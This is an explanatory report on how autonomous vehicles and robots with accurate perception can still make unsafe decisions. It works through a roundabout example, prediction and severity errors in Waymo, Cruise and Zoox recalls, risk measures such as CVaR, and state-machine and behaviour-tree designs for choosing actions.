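# How AI systems with accurate perception make unsafe decisions, and how their decision-making is validated

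## How a system gets from sensing to acting

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without a human in control, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or an insulin pump that sets its own infusion rate. Such a machine can cause harm in two ways. First, its perception, the part that turns sensor data into a description of what is present, where it is and how it is moving, may produce a false description. For example, a car's cameras may miss a cyclist, and the car drives into her. Second, the machine may choose an unsafe action even though the description was accurate in every respect that mattered to the choice. This is a decision error. It happens, for example, when the car's software detects the cyclist and tracks her accurately but still steers the car out in front of her.

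Failures of perception and failures of decision-making need different repairs. A better camera will not help a car that drives at cyclists it has already detected. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) rank decision-making by machines that lack a human grasp of context as the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems, ahead of the use of machine learning.

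### The sense-understand-decide-act cycle

McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York in England, describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps:

- Sense: instruments measure properties of the environment. A barometer, for example, measures air pressure.
- Understand: software derives more abstract properties from the measurements, such as altitude from air pressure, with corrections for temperature and weather.
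- Decide: the system selects a course of action that serves its purpose.
- Act: the system carries out the action, which changes its surroundings or its own state, and the sensors pick up the change on the next pass.

The measured and derived properties together form the world model, the description of the surroundings that perception provides to the rest of the system. The world model must also cover the machine itself, including whether the brakes work. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the decision-making component must treat the world model as true, because it has no other source to check the model against. But no world model matches reality exactly, because signals take time to arrive, software takes time to process them, and every sensor has a finite resolution. The paper therefore counts a mismatch as hazardous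 only when it is significant.

The boundary between understanding and deciding is not always obvious. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) separates them with two questions about a vehicle on the road. "Is there an object in the path of the vehicle?" is part of understanding, and "What am I going to do about it?" is part of deciding. The York group's current manual, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), applies the same division to a medical device. Classifying a patient's vital signs is understanding, while choosing whether to increase the medication is deciding. Leaving the dose unchanged is also a decision, and it can harm the patient by delaying treatment.

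The decision logic consists of everything between the world model and the commanded action: prediction, risk assessment, behaviour selection, the ranking of conflicting goals, and planning. Including prediction in the decision logic is a convention that recent terminology blurs. In much machine-learning research, "world model" now means a learned predictor of how a scene will develop under each possible action. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term this way and warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In the older York usage, the world model describes the present, so a bad forecast based on a correct description is a fault in the decision logic.

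### A cyclist on the roundabout

Both York texts analyse a vehicle that arrives at a British roundabout while a cyclist approaches from the right. This ordinary scene shows what each stage of the decision logic receives and passes on.

The mission planning layer sets the route before the roundabout comes into view. In Autoware, an open-source software package for self-driving vehicles, this layer calculates the route from the map much as a satellite navigation device does, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. It outputs a sequence of lane identifiers from the starting point to the destination. For the car at the roundabout, the sequence amounts to "turn right" and contains no information about cyclists.

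Perception then supplies the world model. Suppose it contains a cyclist in the left-hand lane of the roundabout. She is 12 metres from the point where her path would cross the car's, and she is moving at 4 metres per second. The car is 15 metres from the same point and moving at 5 metres per second.

The prediction stage takes these positions and speeds and produces possible futures, ideally each with a probability. The cyclist might leave by the exit just before the car's entry, or she might ride on across the car's path. A motorist in the left-hand lane would probably be leaving. The lane is a much weaker clue for a cyclist, because the British Highway Code, in *Using the road 159 to 203*, allows cyclists to stay in the left-hand lane while they continue around. Cyclists doing this should signal right, but the Code also warns drivers that others may signal wrongly or not at all. The prediction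 therefore depends on how the system labels the road user, and a wrong label can make the prediction wrong. Molloy and McDermid note that misclassification of this kind was one factor in the investigation of the fatal Uber test-car collision in Tempe, Arizona.

Risk assessment uses the predicted futures to estimate, for each available option, how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The car can change only its speed and direction, so its main options are to enter or to stop and wait. If the cyclist rides on and the car enters at its present speed, both reach the crossing point after three seconds. If she leaves, there is no collision. Severity matters as much as likelihood, so an unlikely future can determine the choice if the harm would be severe enough. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a pedestrian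 who might step out from behind an obstruction. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the occupants of a car struck at a roundabout may escape with minor injuries, while a cyclist may die. A misjudged severity for a utility pole led to a recall of Waymo's driverless cars in 2024. Waiting also carries some risk, since a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Behaviour selection uses the risk estimates, the traffic rules and the route to choose a high-level action. Here the output is "give way", which fits both the risk estimates and the Highway Code rule that drivers should give priority to cyclists on the roundabout.

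Path planning turns that choice into positions and speeds. In Autoware, a behaviour layer sets approximate positions, a maximum speed and the drivable area, and a motion layer refines these into a final trajectory. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and the give-way line is 10 metres ahead, it can stop at the line by braking gently, at a constant v²/2d = 25/20 = 1.25 metres per second squared. TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, requires in its archived design notes that the trajectory be smooth and possible for the vehicle to follow. Control receives the trajectory and issues the brake and steering commands.

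The car slows, the cyclist perhaps notices and speeds up, and the software builds a new world model and repeats the process. Ma and colleagues stress that waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how other people respond, so the future that the software has to predict depends partly on an action it has not yet chosen.

A decision error can enter at any of these stages even when the cyclist's position, speed and label are correct throughout. The prediction may include only the future in which the cyclist leaves. The risk assessment may rate a collision with a bicycle as mild because the car would suffer little damage. Behaviour selection may put progress ahead of priority, or it may correctly decide to wait but the path planner may start braking too late. Errors also arise between layers. TIER IV's *Planning Architecture Rationale* compares designs with and without feedback from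 the motion layer to the behaviour layer on whether the chosen behaviour is achievable. Without this feedback, the software can commit to a gap that the car cannot use. However, the feedback ties the two layers closely together, which makes either one harder to replace.

### Right and wrong beliefs, safe and unsafe actions

York's engineers use the term "belief state" for what the world model contains when the system makes a decision. The belief state may or may not match the real situation, and the action may be safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations.

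| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate belief** | The software registers the cyclist and the car waits. | The software registers the cyclist and the car enters in front of her: a decision error. |
| **Wrong belief** | The software misses the cyclist, but the car waits for some other reason. | The software misses the cyclist and the car enters. |

Accident reports and safety research on perception mostly deal with the lower right-hand cell. This report is about the upper right-hand cell. McDermid and colleagues describe a matching analysis of decision-making, which looks for decisions that would be undesirable even given a "perfect" world model. The insulin pump is an example that involves no movement. In one scenario from Hawkins and colleagues, the pump correctly registers a rise in the patient's blood sugar but doesn't change the infusion rate, so the patient's blood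 sugar can climb to a dangerous level.

A system can act safely even when it misunderstands its situation, and this case is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong. Osborne and colleagues used a method called Decision Safety Analysis to draw up a table that includes such a case, for a small robot that carries packages around a university building. The robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. In one row, the corner is missing from the robot's world model, but the robot happens to take another route. They mark the result as safe "but predicated on erroneous understanding". On a day when the usual route around the corner was quicker, the robot would take the corner at full speed.

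In another row, the world model contains a blind corner that does not exist, and the robot carries on at its current speed. Nothing bad follows, but only because two faults cancel out: the world model is wrong, and the planning software fails to slow the robot for a corner in that model. If engineers repaired only the perception fault, the robot would still fail to slow down at the first real blind corner. A decision error can also be harmless when perception is correct. On the road, a car may pull out in front of a cyclist whom its software has registered, and she may brake in time. Counting collisions would miss this error.

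A test has to record the real situation, the system's belief about it and the action the system took, because the outcome alone is not enough to distinguish sound decisions from lucky ones. The belief is needed to find the cause of a hazard, but not to describe the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of the environment and the decision, because a cyclist is in the same danger whether the software missed her or misjudged her.

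### Accurate enough for what?

The definition of a decision error depends on the phrase "in every respect that mattered to the choice". This is harder to apply than it looks, because a world model can give every object the correct position and label and still lack information needed for the decision.

A humanoid robot may have the exact position of a box and the right name for it, and still topple when lifting it because its world model doesn't include mass. Ma and colleagues discuss a humanoid carrying a load on ground of uncertain friction. The load changes the robot's balance so much that it may have to adjust its support before it can even stop and wait. In the roundabout scene, the cyclist's intent is missing, because her lane fits both of her possible plans. Positions and labels also don't show how traffic rules apply to a scene. Drivers normally give way to traffic from the right at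 a roundabout, but under the Highway Code they should check whether road markings allow them to enter without giving way. Two junctions with identical traffic can therefore call for different actions.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a rarer case, in which a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lanes beside it may be clear, so an accurate description of the free space would permit the car to drive past, but the fire should change that decision. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to produce a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around.

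How much detail a world model needs depends on where the system will work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which a system is designed to operate. The York group calls its more general version an operational domain model. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues argue that "people" is too coarse a category, because the differences between children and adults affect safety. They also warn that too many distinctions make the analysis intractable, because each one multiplies the combinations that engineers have to consider.

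Ma and colleagues propose testing whether a piece of evidence is relevant to a decision by changing it while holding the task, the candidate actions, the time horizon and the safety requirements fixed. The evidence is relevant if the ranking of the actions changes or an action stops being acceptable. A guardrail and a neighbouring vehicle that together remove a car's escape space would count as relevant even when the predicted images and paths look almost the same with and without them.

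Where the fault lies when such a detail is missing depends on the design, and engineers can settle this in advance. For the delivery robot, Osborne and colleagues wrote a safety requirement that it be aware of blind corners on its planned path, including temporary ones, such as those created by a bag left against a desk. This requirement applies to the robot's understanding, and the robot might meet it by detecting that its depth camera cannot see as far as usual. A separate requirement, to slow to 0.25 metres per second at a blind corner, applies to the decision logic. Under these two requirements, a robot that has the corner in its world model but fails to slow has made a decision error. If no requirement had covered blind corners in the world model, the fault would lie in the specification, and neither component would have broken its requirements.

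In some designs, a single component handles both understanding and deciding. Waymo describes a "World Decoder" that produces detailed maps, which are part of understanding, and predicts what other road users will do. The same decoder generates trajectories for the car, which are part of deciding. To keep the two functions distinguishable, Waymo has its model also output explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout, against which it can check a proposed trajectory.

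### Hand-written, optimising and learned decision logic

The stages describe what decision logic has to do, and engineers can build each of them in several ways.

In hand-written logic, a person specifies the rules, for example that the vehicle must wait if a cyclist on the roundabout will reach the crossing point within a set number of seconds. Anyone can read and check such a rule, but it can fail in situations its author did not foresee, such as when a cyclist stops halfway round. Autoware's default planner is rule-based.

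With optimising logic, engineers write a cost function, for example J = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort, and set limits that no option may break. The software then searches for the permitted option with the lowest J. This handles combinations that nobody listed in advance. But if the weight on delay is too high, entering in front of the cyclist can have a lower J than waiting, even when every calculation is correct. Many systems combine the approaches. Apollo, another driving software package, divides driving into scenarios such as intersections and parking, and TIER IV notes that it uses both "deciders" and "optimizers" in each one.

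Learned logic is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. The policy is usually a neural network trained on recorded driving or through rewards in simulation. Engineers don't write the rule, so no one can find it by reading the code, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on what the training covered. Waymo trains its driver partly with rewards and penalties in simulation, and a separate layer on the vehicle verifies the trajectories that the network generates. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors take on risk by relying on single end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data into driving commands.

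Engineers can change the kind of decision logic a system uses while keeping the rest of the system the same. In Autoware, a setting in the *Planning* component replaces the rule-based modules with a learned planner. The learned planner also takes tracked objects as an input, but its outputs have the same format. Engineers can therefore give both planners the same roundabout scene, with the cyclist correctly described, and compare what each one does.

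## Judging how dangerous each option is

At the roundabout, the car's software has to compare entering with waiting before it knows what the cyclist will do. It summarizes the futures it predicts for each option as a risk figure. Engineers use several kinds of risk figure, which can rank the same options differently.

### From predictions to a risk figure

The simplest measure of danger is time to collision, the time before two road users meet if both keep their present speed and direction. For a car behind another vehicle, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 30/5 = 6 seconds. Where two paths cross, the software instead compares the times at which the road users would reach the crossing point. At the roundabout, both times are three seconds, which indicates a collision.

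Time to collision needs no probabilities, and software can recalculate it many times a second. But it relies on a prediction that speed and direction will stay constant, which is wrong if the cyclist turns off. It can also miss danger. A car one metre behind a lorry at the same speed has no finite time to collision, although it would hit the lorry if the lorry braked. Time to collision also does not measure severity, since it is the same for a child and a cardboard box at the same distance.

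To calculate an option's collision probability, the software considers several possible futures instead of assuming one, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the car hits something. Suppose the prediction stage gives a probability of 0.7 that the cyclist leaves the roundabout and 0.3 that she rides on. Entering leads to a collision only if she rides on, so its collision probability is 0.3. Real predictions cover a continuous range of positions and speeds, so the software can estimate the collision probability by randomly sampling many predicted futures and calculating the share that end in a collision.

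Expected harm adds severity. The software multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and sums the results:

expected harm of an option = Σ (probability of outcome × severity of outcome)

If entering has a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist, and that collision has a severity of 1,000, the expected harm of entering is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. If waiting has a 2% chance of causing a rear-end bump with a severity of 20, its expected harm is 0.4. Severity can be measured in any unit, as long as every outcome uses the same one. An error in either the probabilities or the severities can reverse the ranking. One of Waymo's two 2024 recalls involved a probability error, and the other involved a severity error.

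### Wrong predictions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car without passengers came up behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

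Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle pointed to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of lining up behind the truck. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said that this "persistent orientation mismatch" led the car to mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo did not publish the predicted path. But vehicles normally travel in the direction they point, and software that relied on this would mispredict the path of a pickup towed at an angle, even if it had the pickup's position and angle exactly right.

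The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo had finished updating their software on 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the report.

An earlier recall gives clearer evidence that prediction can fail even when perception works. In early 2023, a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* quotes the company's description of the fault, which could occur when the software had perceived both the front and rear sections of such a vehicle. The software still based its prediction on the front section, which was by then out of view, so the car began to brake too late, Cruise reported.

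Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, recalled 270 vehicles in 2025 because they could be too confident in predicting another car's movements. On 8 April, a passenger car in Las Vegas slowly approached the path of an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side. The robotaxi predicted that the car would continue forward, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped and the two collided (Carrier Management, 2025). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox gave the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction", which its vehicles could make at speeds above 40 miles per hour. Zoox had updated all the affected vehicles on public roads by 17 April, according to NHTSA.

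Overconfidence matters because the choice also depends on the probability of the less likely future. Suppose a collision with the stopped car has a severity of 50, and braking hard at the outset would avoid the collision but has a severity of 5. Hard braking is worthwhile whenever the probability that the other car stops exceeds 5/50 = 0.1. If the true probability is 0.3, not braking has an expected harm of 15, so the robotaxi should brake. If the software puts the probability at 0.02, the expected harm appears to be only 1 and the robotaxi doesn't brake hard. At either probability, the other car is most likely to continue, so a test that checks only how often the most likely future comes true would give the same score to software that uses either one.

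A wrong conclusion about another vehicle can also make a stationary car start moving. In the school-bus recall that Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), stopped cars could set off again too early because the software had determined that they might be impeding the bus.

### Right position, wrong severity

A severity error can cause a collision even when the prediction is good. Suppose an object lies in a car's path, and the probability of hitting it is 0.9 if the car drives on. Swerving avoids the object but has an expected harm of 5, from discomfort and the risk of leaving the lane. If the software rates the severity of hitting the object at 1, driving on has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This is less than 5, so the car drives on. If the software rates the severity at 50, driving on has an expected harm of 45, so the car swerves.

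The car locates the object exactly in both cases. Its choice changes at a severity rating of 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and below that it drives into the object. Even if better sensors raised the estimated collision probability from 0.9 to 1, the calculated harm of driving on would still be only 1.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The car suffered some damage and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

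- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

A damage score is useful because a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it. Waymo reported no error in the pole's position, and the system could not have scored an object it had not detected. The collision therefore resembles the worked example, in which the car detects an object but treats it as nearly harmless to hit. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to the map so that a car would have a second reason to keep away.

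Waymo attributed the damage score to its perception system, whereas this report treats estimating severity as part of the decision logic. If the score is a property of the object, like its mass, then the car's world model was wrong about the pole and the collision was due to a perception error. If the score is an estimate of harm, the car had an adequate description of the pole but made a decision error.

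Perception could reasonably supply a pole's hardness and how firmly it is anchored in the ground, since both are facts about the pole. But the damage from a collision also depends on the car's speed and angle, which differ from one option to another. A single score per object, fixed before the planner has proposed a path, therefore can't be a full estimate of severity.

The boundary also affects testing. If engineers give the decision logic a perfect world model that includes a correct damage score, the car avoids the pole and the test misses the fault. To find the fault, they would have to supply only the pole's position, shape and label, and test the scoring software together with the planner.

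### Water of unknown depth

In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over a hazard that its software could detect. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026), came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car away (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

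Slowing down reduces the damage from many hazards, but it is a poor compromise when the water may be deep, because the car still ends up in it. Suppose the water has a 10% chance of being deep enough to cause 100 units of harm and is otherwise harmless, while stopping causes 5 units. Driving through has an expected harm of 10 units, so the car should stop. If the chance of deep water were 3%, or the harm from it were only 40 units, the expected harm would fall below 5 units and the car would drive on.

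Waymo has not said publicly whether its software made a calculation of this kind or followed a rule to slow down for water on faster roads. The fault may therefore lie in how the software estimated probability, how it estimated severity or how it chose a behaviour. All three are part of the decision logic, and the world model already contained the warning needed for the decision.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could operate. This reduces how often a car has to decide whether to drive onto a flooded road, but it doesn't correct the decision. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in its letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and it required an amended report.

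Later that month, several Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. The company told the city's newspaper that the flooding began before the flash flood advisory went out (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). A passenger whose car got stuck three times recalled that, under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. She believed the car had failed to sense the water, which would make this a perception error, so the Atlanta case is weaker evidence about decision-making than the April event.

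The problem returned in November 2026, when Waymo robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*).

Excessive caution also causes problems. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a street in Austin with water on the road, although witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane were getting through without trouble. If engineers make a car stop at a lower estimated chance of deep water, it will enter fewer floods but block more passable roads.

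### Average loss and tail loss

Expected harm is an average, so it can be low even when an option carries a small chance of disaster. Suppose option A, driving through the water, has a 1% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss, while option B, taking a detour, has a certain loss of 2. The average loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for A and 2 for B, so a planner that minimises the average chooses A.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5%. For A, these are the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 4% with no loss, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0)/0.05 = 20. Every outcome for B is a loss of 2, so its CVaR is 2. A planner that minimises CVaR chooses B.

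| Measure | Option A | Option B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 2 | A |
| Value at risk, 5% | 0 | 2 | A |
| Conditional value at risk, 5% | 20 | 2 | B |
| Worst case | 100 | 2 | B |

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the outcome has at most a given chance of exceeding. At 5% it is zero for option A, because the chance of losing anything is only 1%. CVaR averages the value at risk over the whole tail. For a random loss Z and a tail share α:

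CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_s(Z) ds

For option A, this is 1/α when α is at least 1%. That is less than B's loss of 2 only when α is above 50%, so the preference for B doesn't depend on setting α to exactly 5%.

There is still a case for choosing by average loss when losses add up and money can compensate for them. A company whose cars face this choice a million times would lose about 1 million units with option A and 2 million with option B, so A would be the better choice. The argument is weaker if the loss of 100 represents a death, because smaller losses on other journeys don't make up for it.

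### The case for coherent risk measures

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) set out conditions that any sensible measure of risk in robotics should meet. They doubted that a passenger would be content to hear that her car does not crash on average. A planner that considered only the worst case would be no better, because a car that aimed only to avoid crashing would stay parked.

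To give risk a concrete meaning, they imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner has to deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the possible costs. The required deposit, ρ(Z), is the risk of the random cost Z. Four of their conditions define a "coherent" risk measure, a concept they took from finance:

- Monotonicity: if Z is no greater than Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that never costs more than another cannot require a larger deposit.
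- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0. If all costs double, so does the deposit.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no larger deposit than the two separately, because one may do well when the other fails.

Majumdar and Pavone add two more conditions. If two costs always rise and fall together, combining them must not reduce the risk. Two costs with the same probability distribution must also have the same risk.

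Their main argument for these conditions is that common measures which violate them can lead a robot to make absurd choices. One such measure adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose a robot must choose between two controllers, the programs that direct its movements, and four outcomes are equally likely. The first controller's costs in these outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller costs less in one outcome and the same in the other three. But its mean plus variance is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, while the second controller's is 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375. The robot therefore chooses the second controller, because its costs vary less.

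Value at risk fails more dangerously. In another example from the same paper, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first option's losses in those outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and 10 billion. At the 30% level, value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot minimising value at risk picks the second and accepts a 20% chance of losing 10 billion. A robot minimising CVaR picks the first.

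This failure matters for planners that cap the probability of collision, because such a cap is mathematically a limit on value at risk. Majumdar and Pavone accept the cap for events that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but not where the size of the loss matters. Under a 1% cap, a 1% chance of scraping a kerb and a 1% chance of killing a cyclist are equally acceptable.

The six conditions don't settle the choice between options A and B, however, because the average, the worst case and CVaR all meet them. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the tail. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that engineers could infer this from how people judge risk in the same task. They also question whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid's torso upright while its gaze follows a target, because the robot can't perform the two parts independently.

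CVaR can give inconsistent results when a planner recalculates risk as events unfold. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan's CVaR is unacceptable at the start but would be acceptable in every situation that could arise one step later. They recommend applying the risk measure step by step, from the last step back to the first, which prevents such reversals but makes the final figure harder to interpret. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey of tail measures in planning, control and verification, distinguishes these step-by-step, or dynamic, measures from static ones, which assess risk only under current conditions.

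### Probabilities that nobody has

A serious objection to tail measures is that they depend on the probabilities of rare events, which engineers know least about. If p is the chance of the large loss in option A, the option's 5% CVaR is 100p/0.05 = 2,000p, for any p up to 5%. Option B is clearly better if p is 1%, which gives a CVaR of 20 for option A, but the options tie if p is 0.1%, which gives a CVaR of 2. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without the large loss. The average loss also depends on p, but an error in p changes the 5% CVaR by 20 times as much.

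Some hazards occur too rarely for counts to show how likely they are. By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. Both collisions behind the company's first recall happened on the same day and involved the same pickup, which was being towed at an unusual angle. Those miles gave almost no basis for estimating how often a car will meet a vehicle towed that way.

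Majumdar and Pavone's mathematics offers a partial answer. Every coherent risk measure is equal to the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max E_p[Z], over all distributions p in the set

A planner that uses a coherent measure therefore allows for the possibility that its probabilities are wrong. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely as the original estimate. In option A, the worst of these distributions raises the chance of the large loss from 1% to 20%, and 0.2 × 100 gives the same figure of 20 as before.

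But if the prediction stage leaves out the future in which the pickup stays at an angle in the lane, no choice of tail share will bring that future back, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. With an overconfident prediction such as Zoox's, the result depends on how much the prediction understates the probability. If the true probability is 0.3, multiplying by 20 is enough to correct a prediction of 0.02 but not one of 0.001. Minimum safe distances don't require such probabilities because they use fixed assumptions about how hard vehicles can brake and accelerate.

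### Which uncertainties change the decision

A planner doesn't need precise knowledge of everything around the car. It can ignore an unidentified object on the far pavement if the car would take the same path whatever the object was. Ma and colleagues apply the same idea when they test whether evidence is relevant by checking whether changing it changes the ranking of the actions. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a quantity that a car can estimate while driving.

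Chen and colleagues' system, SIGMA, combines a fast planner on the car with a slower vision-language model on a remote server. The slower model can identify unfamiliar objects, but its answer may arrive too late, so SIGMA has to decide when to query it. SIGMA constructs several plausible versions of the scene, varying the identity and exact position of the uncertain objects, and simulates the planner's response to each. It then estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan, as measured by a weighted sum of the path's length, travel time, smoothness and collision risk. The researchers call this improvement the expected planning gain.

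In the flooded-road example, there is a 10% chance that the water is deep, and the loss is 100 for driving into deep water and 5 for stopping. The car's best choice is to stop, for a loss of 5. If it could first find out the depth, it would drive through shallow water with no loss and stop only for deep water, for an average loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Knowing the depth is therefore worth 4.5 units, and the car should accept a delay to find out if the delay adds a loss of less than that. If the water were on a side street away from the route, the depth would be just as uncertain, but knowing it would be worth nothing because it would not affect the car's choice.

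Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in CARLA, a driving simulator. Compared with consulting the remote model at fixed intervals, SIGMA halved unnecessary consultations and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. It also cut travel time by up to 26.2% in scenarios with moving obstacles.

These results come from simulation, and they mainly measure efficiency and whether the car reached its destination. The method also depends on estimates that can be wrong. If the cost function rates a collision with a pole as almost harmless, the method will calculate almost no gain from identifying the pole, and the car is unlikely to look again. The same happens if none of the simulated versions of the scene includes the dangerous possibility.

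## Choosing a behaviour, including when to stop

A risk figure ranks the car's options at one moment. The car also needs a rule for choosing an action from this ranking and deciding when to switch to another. Engineers usually write this rule as a state machine, a behaviour tree or a scored list of candidate behaviours.

### Three ways to handle one roundabout

A state machine is a set of behaviours, called states, with conditions for moving from one to another. The car is in exactly one state at a time. A minimal machine for the roundabout has the states "approach", "wait" and "enter", and four transitions:

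- From "approach" to "wait", if a road user with priority will reach the crossing point within five seconds.
- From "approach" to "enter", if the car is at the give-way line and no such road user is coming.
- From "wait" to "enter", as soon as no such road user is coming.
- From "enter" to "approach", when the car has left the roundabout.

As before, the cyclist starts 12 metres from the crossing point at 4 metres per second, and the car is 10 metres from the line at 5 metres per second. If the software checks its conditions once a second, the machine runs as follows.

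| Time | Cyclist's distance from the crossing point | Time until she reaches it | State | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12 m | 3 s | approach → wait | 5 m/s |
| 1 s | 8 m | 2 s | wait | 3.75 m/s |
| 2 s | 4 m | 1 s | wait | 2.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 0 m | 0 s | wait | 1.25 m/s |
| 4 s | 4 m past it | none | wait → enter | 0 m/s |

A behaviour tree, which roboticists borrowed from video games, arranges the same behaviours in order of priority. Several times a second, the software runs through the tree from the top, and each part returns success, failure or "running". A "sequence" runs its parts in order until one fails or is still running. A "selector" runs its parts in order until one succeeds or is still running.

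For the roundabout, a selector needs three branches. The first is a sequence that checks whether anyone with priority is within five seconds and, if so, waits. The second checks whether the car is at or past the line and, if so, enters. The third continues the approach. At 0 seconds the first check succeeds and "wait" returns "running", so the selector goes no further. At 4 seconds the first check fails, the selector tries the second branch, and the car enters.

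The car behaves identically under both designs, but they differ in how easily engineers can extend them. A state machine with n states can have up to n(n − 1) transitions, which is 6 for three states and 90 for ten. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2018) compare these transitions to the "go to" statement in old programming languages, which jumps to another part of a program without returning. A branch of a behaviour tree works more like a function call. It returns a result to the part that called it, so engineers can add a branch without rewriting the others. However, a simple tree starts afresh on every run and has no record of earlier runs unless engineers add one.

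With a scored list, the software calculates a penalty for each candidate behaviour and picks the one with the lowest penalty. In the earlier example, entering had an expected harm of 300 and waiting had 0.4. If each second of delay adds 1, a four-second wait has a total penalty of 4.4, so the car waits. Once the cyclist has passed, the car enters because entering no longer carries a penalty, while further delay still does.

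### Missing transitions and misplaced triggers

The small state machine above has a fault. Once the car is in "enter", the only transition out of that state is to leave the roundabout. If a second cyclist joins from the next arm while the car is going round, the world model contains her, but no transition lets the car respond to her.

The behaviour tree does respond, because the software runs the first branch every time. But "wait" means stopping at the give-way line, which is now behind the car. Both designs need another behaviour for stopping inside the roundabout. A reviewer can find the state machine's missing transition by checking all six pairs of states. A machine with 30 states has 870 pairs, most of which should have no transition, so a dangerous omission is hard to spot.

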